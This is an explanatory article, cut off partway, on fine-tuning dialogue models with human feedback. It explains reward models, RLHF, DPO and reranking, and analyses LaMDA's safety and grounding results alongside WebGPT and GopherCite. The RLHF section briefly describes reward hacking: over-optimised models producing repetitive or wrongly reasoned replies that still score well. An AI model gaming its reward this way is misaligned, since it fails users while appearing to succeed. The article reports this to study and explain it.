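# Human-Feedback Fine-Tuning for Safety and Factual Grounding in Dialogue Models

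## What are safety, groundedness and accuracy, and how are they trained?

A dialogue model is a language model trained to converse with a user over several turns. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on far smaller sets of examples and human judgements, so that it answers questions, declines some requests and, ideally, gets its facts right. Human-feedback fine-tuning is the part of the second stage that uses people's ratings, corrections and preferences. Since the early 2020s, developers have used it to pursue safety (fewer harmful replies), groundedness (more claims supported by a source) and factual accuracy (fewer false statements). A method that improves one of these may not improve the others.

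### Why text prediction produces falsehoods and harm

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the text of the corpus becomes as probable as possible. A text of $k$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_k$ gets the probability

$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before the $t$-th. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this number. Truth and harm appear nowhere in it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, describe the mismatch this way: predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

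The difference is easy to see in a model without fine-tuning. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text that resembles a web page, mentioning Jeb Bush, an executive order, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. A fine-tuned model gives only the name and the dates in office.

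Harmful replies have the same origin. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, reports that larger pre-trained models were hardly safer than small ones. This was expected, because the models predict tokens according to the distribution of the corpus, which contains both safe and unsafe text. Similarly, the paper notes that a model given the opening of a news article will continue in a brisk, confident journalistic style, with no link to any trustworthy source. Models also pick up common errors from the corpus. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is useful for a model to recognise a misconception shared by half the population, but that it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers.

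So far the blame falls on the corpus. A perfectly clean corpus would not be enough, however, and the argument for this comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing statements with an easier job, sorting given statements into valid ones and errors. Call the set of valid statements $\mathcal{V}$ and the set of plausible errors $\mathcal{E}$. The sorting test is half valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half errors, drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that

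$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies (the subscript abbreviates "Is it valid?"). The bars denote the number of statements in each set. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

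Birthdays illustrate the bound. No pattern links a person to a date, so a classifier does little better than chance on birthdays missing from the corpus, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ approaches one half. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, which makes $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ tiny, and $\delta$ is small after ordinary pre-training. The error rate on these birthdays therefore approaches 100%. For facts like these, the share that appears exactly once in the corpus is a good estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

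The theorem has two limits. First, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and it escapes the bound because it predicts text very poorly. Fine-tuning can move a model in that direction. Second, the argument does not cover every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the theory, found no statistical reason for pre-training to produce errors about arithmetic or about things that recur in the corpus, such as the titles of books and articles. Models have still made notorious errors about publications, so something else must contribute. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggests that uneven frequency may contribute. When a wrong name occurs with a given kind of question much more often than the right one, the model's learned prior favours the wrong name, even where the evidence in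 the prompt points to the right one.

### Safety, groundedness, accuracy and hallucination

Thoppilan and colleagues defined safety with an illustrative list of rules that a reply should never break. One group of rules covers risks of harm, such as encouraging self-harm or giving medical or investment advice. Another covers slurs, stereotypes and other unjust treatment of people. The rest cover harmful misinformation and opinions likely to provoke strong disagreement. A reply is safe if raters find that it breaks none of these rules. Safety is therefore separate from accuracy, since a correct statement about a drug dose can be unsafe and a reply that gets a birthday wrong can be safe. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their raters whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They switched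 to narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

Groundedness is the percentage of replies whose claims are supported by an authoritative source, out of all replies that make claims about the external world. A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it isn't counted. A model could keep its groundedness high by rarely claiming anything, so it helps to also look at what Thoppilan and colleagues call informativeness, which is the number of supported replies as a percentage of all replies.

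A claim is factually accurate if it is true, regardless of what source, if any, the reply cites. Accuracy is therefore different from groundedness. Suppose a user asks in December 2026 how old the tennis player Rafael Nadal is. The model replies that Nadal is 35 and links to a reputable profile written in 2021. The source supports the claim, but the claim is false because Nadal was born in June 1986. When the user objects, the model replies that Nadal is 40, which is true, but gives nothing the user could check. A diligent rater might still find a current source and mark the second reply as grounded, so the rating can depend on whether a study's definition requires the reply to cite support or only requires that support exist somewhere. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that grounding does not guarantee accuracy, but it lets users judge a reply by the reliability of its source.

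A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Researchers distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the text that the user supplied, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the first with a question about how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the word in the prompt has only one. A summary that reverses the finding of its source is a more serious example of the same fault. To illustrate the second, they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none of them correct. The distinction matters for human feedback because a rater can catch an intrinsic hallucination by comparing the response with the prompt, but has to do research to catch an extrinsic one.

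Definitions also vary in borderline cases. On tasks such as summarising, Ouyang and colleagues counted any made-up information that was not in the input, so even a true detail would count if the source text lacked it.

### The forms of human feedback

The most direct form of human feedback is a rating on a named attribute, such as safety. A rater reads one reply and marks it yes, no or maybe for that attribute, or scores it from 1 to 5. LaMDA's developers relied on such ratings. The advantage is that it is clear which attribute each label measures.

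Human feedback now usually takes the form of choices between replies. The rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point scale allows a tie and an eight-point scale forces a decision, but Lambert notes that developers mostly reduce both to a winner and a loser before training. Raters can also produce many pairs at once by ranking several replies. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The practical argument for using choices is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

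Written corrections carry more information and cost more to collect. A worker may rewrite a reply to match a source, as LaMDA's workers did, or describe what is wrong with it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) uses the second kind. The model receives its first attempt and the written criticism and produces several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the criticism, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the selected revisions. Only large models of that period could use criticism. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the smallest version 1%.

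Users supply the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates one reply as good or bad, without comparing it to another reply or giving a reason. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a training method designed for such labels, and adds that these richer or more unusual forms of feedback are little used in practice.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reward models

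Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good replies, often written by people, and continue training with the same next-token objective, but compute the loss only on the reply. For InstructGPT this took about 13,000 prompts. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and a good deal of style. However, good examples are expensive, and they show a model what to imitate but not what to avoid. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to a single correct reply that someone could write.

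The next step turns choices into a score. A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its final layer removed and a new one in its place, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

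The left side is the probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$, given the prompt $x$. The function $r$ is the score, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $y_1$ scores 2 and $y_2$ scores 1, the rater prefers $y_1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because only the difference matters, so a high score on its own does not show that a reply is good or true.

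Training then searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of a pair, the reward model $r_\phi$, whose parameters are $\phi$, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the collection of comparisons $\mathcal{D}$. A pair on which the winner leads by one point adds 0.31 to the loss; if the loser leads by one point, the pair adds 1.31.

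Disagreement among raters limits how well any such model can do. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6% accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a target. The language model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The full objective contains a second term:

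$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$. The set of training prompts is $\mathcal{D}$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over replies that the new model writes, and it equals zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model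 closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to increase reward.

In practice, the score is added once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty is applied at each token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the new model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty reduces the reward for that token by about 0.11 points.

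Without a penalty of this kind, the model learns to produce replies that score well for bad reasons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early demonstration, in which researchers optimised a series of summarising models increasingly hard against one reward model and asked people to judge the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people's ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, typical symptoms are repeated text, sudden changes of language and tidy mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers, and most implementations as of 2026 still use the penalty.

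The benefit of the penalty itself is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second, "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty's effect was like stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. The penalty also has a drawback for factual accuracy, because it holds the model close to the SFT model's false statements as well as its true ones.

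### DPO and reranking

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

It is the reference model with every reply made more or less probable according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible reply. Solving for the reward gives

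$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Now the Bradley–Terry formula helps, because it needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies and cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the language model and a file of preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

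The symbols keep their earlier meanings, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the set of comparisons. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each update raises the winner relative to the loser and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

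DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, since it doesn't sample new replies during training. In its inventors' tests, it matched or beat PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Leading developers still use reinforcement learning, though, and Lambert judges that RL-based methods "continue to win out" despite the effort they require.

Reranking doesn't change the model's parameters. The system samples several replies, scores each one and shows the user the best. LaMDA discarded candidates that scored too low on safety, then ranked the rest using its own predicted ratings. Lambert also describes a related method, rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune the model on the top-scoring replies. The training data depends on how those replies are chosen. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four replies to each, taking the best reply per prompt gives every prompt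 one training example. Taking the five best replies overall gives one prompt two examples and leaves out a prompt on which the model did poorly. Either way, selection can only choose among the replies the model produces, so it can't correct a wrong birthday that appears in all of them.

### What a preference label records

Lambert writes that developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. They also use preference labels to train replies to factual questions, which do have right answers. The preferred reply in a pair only has to be better than the other, and both may be false. The instructions given to raters also affect the result. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user while collecting training data for InstructGPT, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the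 final evaluations.

Liu and colleagues reproduce a typical pair from PRISM, a public collection of human judgements on dialogue models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's reply, which was also correct. A rater who knew nothing about South Africa and simply liked the longer, more careful answer would have given the same label.

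## How did LaMDA learn from human ratings?

Google's LaMDA study of January 2022 was the first large test of rated data for both safety and grounding. To make replies safer and better, the developers trained the model to predict the ratings people would give and used those predictions to choose between its drafts. To ground its factual claims, they had workers look the claims up and rewrite the replies, then trained the model to imitate the corrections. Neither method used reinforcement learning. Google launched the Bard chatbot on LaMDA in March 2023, then moved Bard to newer models and renamed it Gemini. The study is still useful because it scored the same kind of model at three sizes, with and without the fine-tuning.

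Thoppilan and colleagues started from pre-trained models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. The pre-training corpus held 1.56 trillion words, half of them from dialogue in public forums. The human-annotated data was less than 0.001% of the size of that corpus. Pre-training the largest model took almost 58 days on 1,024 chips. Fine-tuning it took 36 hours on 64 chips, or roughly one six-hundredth of the chip time.

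### Collecting the ratings

A safety classifier needs examples of unsafe replies, and polite conversation produces few. Google therefore asked people to have natural conversations with LaMDA on any topic, sensitive conversations on a subject they considered controversial or uncomfortable, and adversarial conversations in which they tried at every exchange to provoke a reply that broke the safety rules. The participants, all in the United States, produced 8,000 dialogues with 48,000 turns.

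Three other workers then judged whether each reply broke each rule, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three answered "no" for every rule. Two "maybe" answers on the same rule were therefore enough to fail a reply, but a reply could pass even if one worker saw a clear violation. About 86% of the replies passed. The rest received 5,570 labels for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation, with some replies in more than one category. Misinformation was the least common category, and the rules covered it only when it could cause harm.

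Workers rated quality on a separate set of 6,400 dialogues. Five workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and three of the five had to agree. A sensible reply fits the conversation and contradicts nothing the model wrote earlier. A specific reply would not fit dozens of other conversations, so "Me too" is not a specific answer to someone who loves Eurovision. Rating replies only on sensibleness would reward evasion. In earlier work, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness. The instructions also told workers to mark a reply as not sensible if it was "factually wrong", so the quality ratings included some information about accuracy.

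### One model that writes and scores

A discriminator is a model that scores replies on a named attribute. LaMDA's developers trained a single network to both write and score replies, rather than building separate discriminators. They used two kinds of training text. The first contains a conversation and a reply, and the loss covers only the reply. The second adds the name of an attribute and a rating of 1 or 0, and the loss covers only the rating. To score a new draft, the system appends the attribute's name and uses the probability the model gives to the desired rating as the score. Each score requires processing only a few extra tokens, because the model has already processed the conversation and the draft.

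Unlike a reward model's scores, which only compare replies, a discriminator's score estimates how likely it is that workers would pass this particular reply, so developers can set a minimum. LaMDA samples several drafts, discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Each $P$ is the predicted probability that the reply has the attribute. Suppose one draft scores 0.95 for sensible, 0.4 for specific and 0.1 for interesting, and a second scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. An unweighted sum would rank the second draft higher, by 1.8 to 1.45, but tripling the sensible score puts the first ahead, by 3.35 to 3.0. The researchers chose this weight because it worked well across their metrics. Safety is not part of the sum, so high scores on these three attributes cannot make up for a low safety score.

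The ratings also affected how the model generated replies. The researchers used the discriminators to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training corpus, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned the model to produce replies like them. This resembles rejection sampling, except that the replies came from the corpus rather than the model.

The published examples show both a benefit and a drawback. When asked how to poison a girlfriend, the pre-trained model said that poisoning is hard to prove, while LaMDA replied "Don't poison her" and asked what the problem was. When asked which essential oils help a kidney infection, the pre-trained model answered "Uranium", while LaMDA recommended a doctor. But when a user wrote about feeling depressed, the pre-trained model suggested a walk, a friend and finally a psychiatrist, while LaMDA suggested a stand-up comedy show. The safety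 rules discouraged medical advice, and a reply can follow them yet be less helpful to someone in trouble.

### Learning to search and revise

For grounding, the developers collected another 4,000 dialogues, with 40,000 turns, in which workers steered the conversation towards information. For each statement, a worker first decided whether it contained a claim that might need a source. Workers excluded common sense and claims about the model's improvised persona, such as having "baked three cakes last week". If a claim remained, the worker searched for evidence and could rewrite the statement to fit the results, adding links if the evidence came from the open web. The developers also collected another 9,000 turns labelled for whether a query or revision was correct.

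The workers and the model used the same tools: a search system, a calculator and a translator. Each tool takes a line of text and returns any results it can. Every query a worker typed was therefore a direct example of what the model should type.

The model learned two tasks from these records. The first is to write a query based on the conversation and its own first draft. The second is to use these, along with the query and its result, to write either a revised reply or another query. The first word of the output determines whether the text goes to the tools or to the user. The developers wrote no rule for when to search, but they cap the number of rounds to prevent an endless loop.

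Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. One of them asked LaMDA what it thought of her work. The first draft included praise for her work, a preference for the later pieces and a claim that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. That claim sounds plausible but is wrong, because Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

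The model then sent a query containing both artists' names. The first result came from a gallery's collection pages and described Gascoigne as an inspiration to people who find their calling late in life. The model sent the same query again and got the second-ranked passage from the same source, which mentioned that she had practised ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. The final reply called the course of her life inspiring, mentioned the flower arranging and linked to the gallery.

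Neither passage supported or contradicted the claim about Miró, and the model replaced it with something they did support. That is sensible in casual conversation. It would help less if the user had asked whether Gascoigne influenced Miró, because the model would then need evidence against the claim, not just another fact to replace it.

### Results at three sizes

The researchers tested the models' safety on 1,458 turns held out from the adversarial conversations, and their groundedness on 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, a public collection of dialogues on many topics. As Thoppilan and colleagues noted in their public summary, both test sets were designed to be especially difficult, so the scores do not estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

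| Model | Safety (%) | Groundedness (%) | Informativeness (%) | Replies with unsupported claims (% of all replies) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2B, pre-trained | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 | 35.7 |
| 8B, pre-trained | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 | 33.1 |
| 137B, pre-trained | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| 137B, after quality and safety tuning | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 23.9 |
| 2B, full LaMDA | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 | 37.1 |
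| 8B, full LaMDA | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 | 27.5 |
| 137B, full LaMDA | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 | 22.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. For the full 137B model, supported replies make up 62.3% of all replies and 73.2% of those that make claims. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 85.1% of all replies make claims. Subtracting the 62.3% that are supported leaves 22.8% of all replies with claims that the raters did not find supported.

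Safety depended far more on fine-tuning than on size. Making the pre-trained model nearly seventy times larger raised its safety score by 3.2 points. The fully tuned 2B model was safer than the untuned 137B model. At the largest size, fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%, and nearly all of the drop came from the first stage. Among the tuned models, the largest beat the smallest by 1.4 points, or about 20 replies out of 1,458. That looks like weak support for the scaling part of Thoppilan and colleagues' conclusion that scaling together with fine-tuning significantly improves safety.

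Size mattered more for groundedness. Even with access to search, the full 2B model scored below the untuned 137B model and 20 points below the full 137B model. Fine-tuning also helped at every size. The largest model gained 15.3 points, 10 of them from the quality and safety stage, before it had learned to search. One likely reason is that raters were told to fail factually wrong replies on sensibleness, which had triple weight in the ranking. The researchers did not test this explanation.

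The search stage then raised groundedness from 67.9% to 73.2%, but the share of all replies with unsupported claims fell only from 23.9% to 22.8% because the model began to make claims more often. Search training mostly added supported information rather than removing unsupported claims. In the 2B model, the full training slightly increased the number of replies with unsupported claims, though only by about 11 in the test. These changes help users who want to learn something but do very little for those who mainly want to avoid being misled.

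The full 137B model also reached 65% citation accuracy, which measures how often it linked to its sources when it made claims, excluding well-known facts such as horses having four legs. An answer with a link could still be wrong. When a user asked how many of 184,624 apples would remain after giving away 18,371, LaMDA answered 6 and linked to a homework site. In another conversation, it twice resisted the suggestion that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then said a few turns later that he had brought back moon rock.

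A reply could count as grounded without including a link. Workers were asked to check every factual claim with a search tool and reject the reply if any claim went against the general consensus they found. In practice, LaMDA's groundedness score therefore measures whether support exists somewhere, which is close to measuring factual accuracy. It also rates each reply as a whole, whereas some later hallucination metrics assess each claim separately.

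### Comparison with people

The researchers also had crowdworkers write replies to samples from the same tests, with instructions to be safe, grounded and informative. LaMDA remained well below them on safety. It was more informative than crowdworkers who had no search tools, but far less informative and grounded than those who had them. The second comparison is fairer, because LaMDA could also look things up.

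Comparing LaMDA with crowdworkers may overstate its quality. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers had no extensive training and no incentive to write especially good replies. The lack of incentive probably explains why LaMDA scored higher than they did on interestingness.

A smaller trial tested the model in two roles. In the first, the developers gave it a single opening line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest and invited questions. Crowdworkers talked to it, and other crowdworkers rated 65% of its replies helpful, meaning both correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pre-trained model in the same role. Yet roughly 30% of the Everest replies contained facts that workers could not attribute to any known source, somewhat worse than the 22.8% on the main test, perhaps because people mostly asked Everest factual questions. In the second role, a music recommender,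 about 7% of the model's replies contained a broken link.

### Rated data or access to search?

The study separates the effects of scale and fine-tuning fairly well, because the researchers fine-tuned models of three sizes in the same way and ran the same tests before and after. The untuned models also generated 16 drafts and selected one by its probability and length, so the tuned models' lead does not come merely from having several attempts.

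It is hard to tell which part of the method produced the gain, because the search stage added the workers' corrections and the tools at the same time. Separating their effects would require testing one model with search but no training on the corrections, and another trained on the corrections but without search when answering. The researchers report neither test. Access to the tools alone may account for part of the gain, since crowdworkers also made well-supported claims more often when they had the tools. Other researchers later added a similar search-and-revise step to models without retraining them. But a model must write good queries to benefit from search, and the corrections taught LaMDA to do that.

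The first stage has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it combined filtering and ranking drafts by predicted ratings with fine-tuning on the 800,000 selected turns. Safety rose 6.6 points with these methods combined, and it is unclear from the scores whether filtering the drafts alone would have produced most of that gain.

### Whose judgement the ratings recorded

Crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so a safety score of 95.2% means that a majority of raters judged the reply safe in 95.2% of cases. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined patterns of disagreement among the crowdworkers.

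In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate all 350 conversations selected from LaMDA's safety conversations. They recruited raters across age and ethnic groups, then removed 19 for careless work. Trust and safety specialists at Google rated the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30%, the specialists found the conversation unsafe but the majority found it safe, and the reverse happened in 4%.

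If this pattern held across the training data, LaMDA's filter learned to pass many replies that specialists would have blocked. The exact figure does not apply to that data, because Aroyo and colleagues chose provocative conversations and balanced them between safe and unsafe labels. Disagreement also does not always mean that the crowd made a mistake. Agreement varied between ethnic groups, and the researchers could not fully separate sincere differences of view from errors or poor questions.

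Majority voting discards differences among raters, and later evidence suggests that this can make a model less safe. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared ways of combining raters' judgements and found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more effectively than majority voting. The experiment did not retrain LaMDA, so it shows only that the method of combining ratings can matter a great deal. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) builds on the LaMDA conversations to study how judgements vary with gender, race, age and education, but notes that the pool of raters is demographically unbalanced.

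Google's researchers wrote LaMDA's rules for American society, and all of the fine-tuning data was in English. The workers were disproportionately aged 25 to 34. Thoppilan and colleagues recognised that a single set of labels could not have represented conflicting norms in any case. A developer in another country would therefore need to involve local people in both writing the rules and applying them.

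Most people who tried to provoke LaMDA found common problems, so rare but severe ones could be missing from both the training data and the test. Some harms also can't be seen in any single reply. For example, a model might almost never describe a woman as a chief executive, even though none of its sentences breaks a rule. The ratings also missed effects that build up over time, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

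LaMDA's safety score treated every violation alike. Gratuitous profanity and instructions for a violent assault each counted as one unsafe reply, and developers could not give one rule more weight than another. The workers had judged each rule separately, but Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper on DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, that LaMDA's developers did not use these separate judgements when reducing or measuring violations.

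## How do preference ratings teach models to cite evidence and follow rules?

LaMDA learned to cite sources by imitating workers who looked claims up and rewrote its replies. Three systems from the same period, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, also learned from comparisons between replies. A rater with nothing to check the replies against may prefer a false one, so all three systems show raters passages from web pages as evidence, and the raters judge whether the passages support the answer. This is much easier than judging whether the answer is true, but a supported answer can still be false if the passage is wrong.

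### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text at its current position on the page. It responds with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software saves each quotation with the page's title and domain name. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it receives the question and the saved quotations and writes its answer from them.

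A pre-trained model hasn't been trained to use these commands, so people first demonstrated the task by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser. Supervised fine-tuning used their roughly 6,000 demonstrations. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers, with instructions to look for relevance, coherence and trustworthy references. About 16,000 of these pairs were used to train the final reward model.

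The best WebGPT system had 175 billion parameters and used reranking, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The first result is more informative because both sides had references, and a model that merely imitated the demonstrators would not be expected to exceed 50%. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's references to make the two sides look alike, so raters had no sources to check.

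Reinforcement learning helped less than reranking. Raters preferred the reranked model to the plain SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two helped little more than reranking alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling many answers lets the system visit more websites and judge them with hindsight, while reinforcement learning reduces the variety of answers and exploits flaws in the reward model more easily. However, reranking takes more compute because every question requires 64 attempts.

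The researchers did not directly measure how often WebGPT hallucinated, because their raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. They instead tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, a claim for which it had found a source.

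### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) replaced the browser with a single search. Their model, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google, reads long extracts from the results, and writes a claim followed by a page title and a quotation. Once it starts a quotation, it can output only text that occurs in the document, so it can't invent one. People must still judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

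Raters judged whether each reply was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable, on-topic response to the question, and whether it was *supported*, meaning it came with enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. A reply had to be both to count. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page stating that. The answer was supported but not plausible, because it explained nothing. When asked for the day on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, it gave a precise date, which was plausible but not supported because the verses it quoted contained no date.

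The researchers prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to generate tens of thousands of candidate examples instead of paying people to write them. Raters picked out about 5,000 good ones for fine-tuning. The researchers used another 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model to predict which reply raters preferred and whether each reply was plausible and supported. Like the user, the reward model received only the quoted part of the document.

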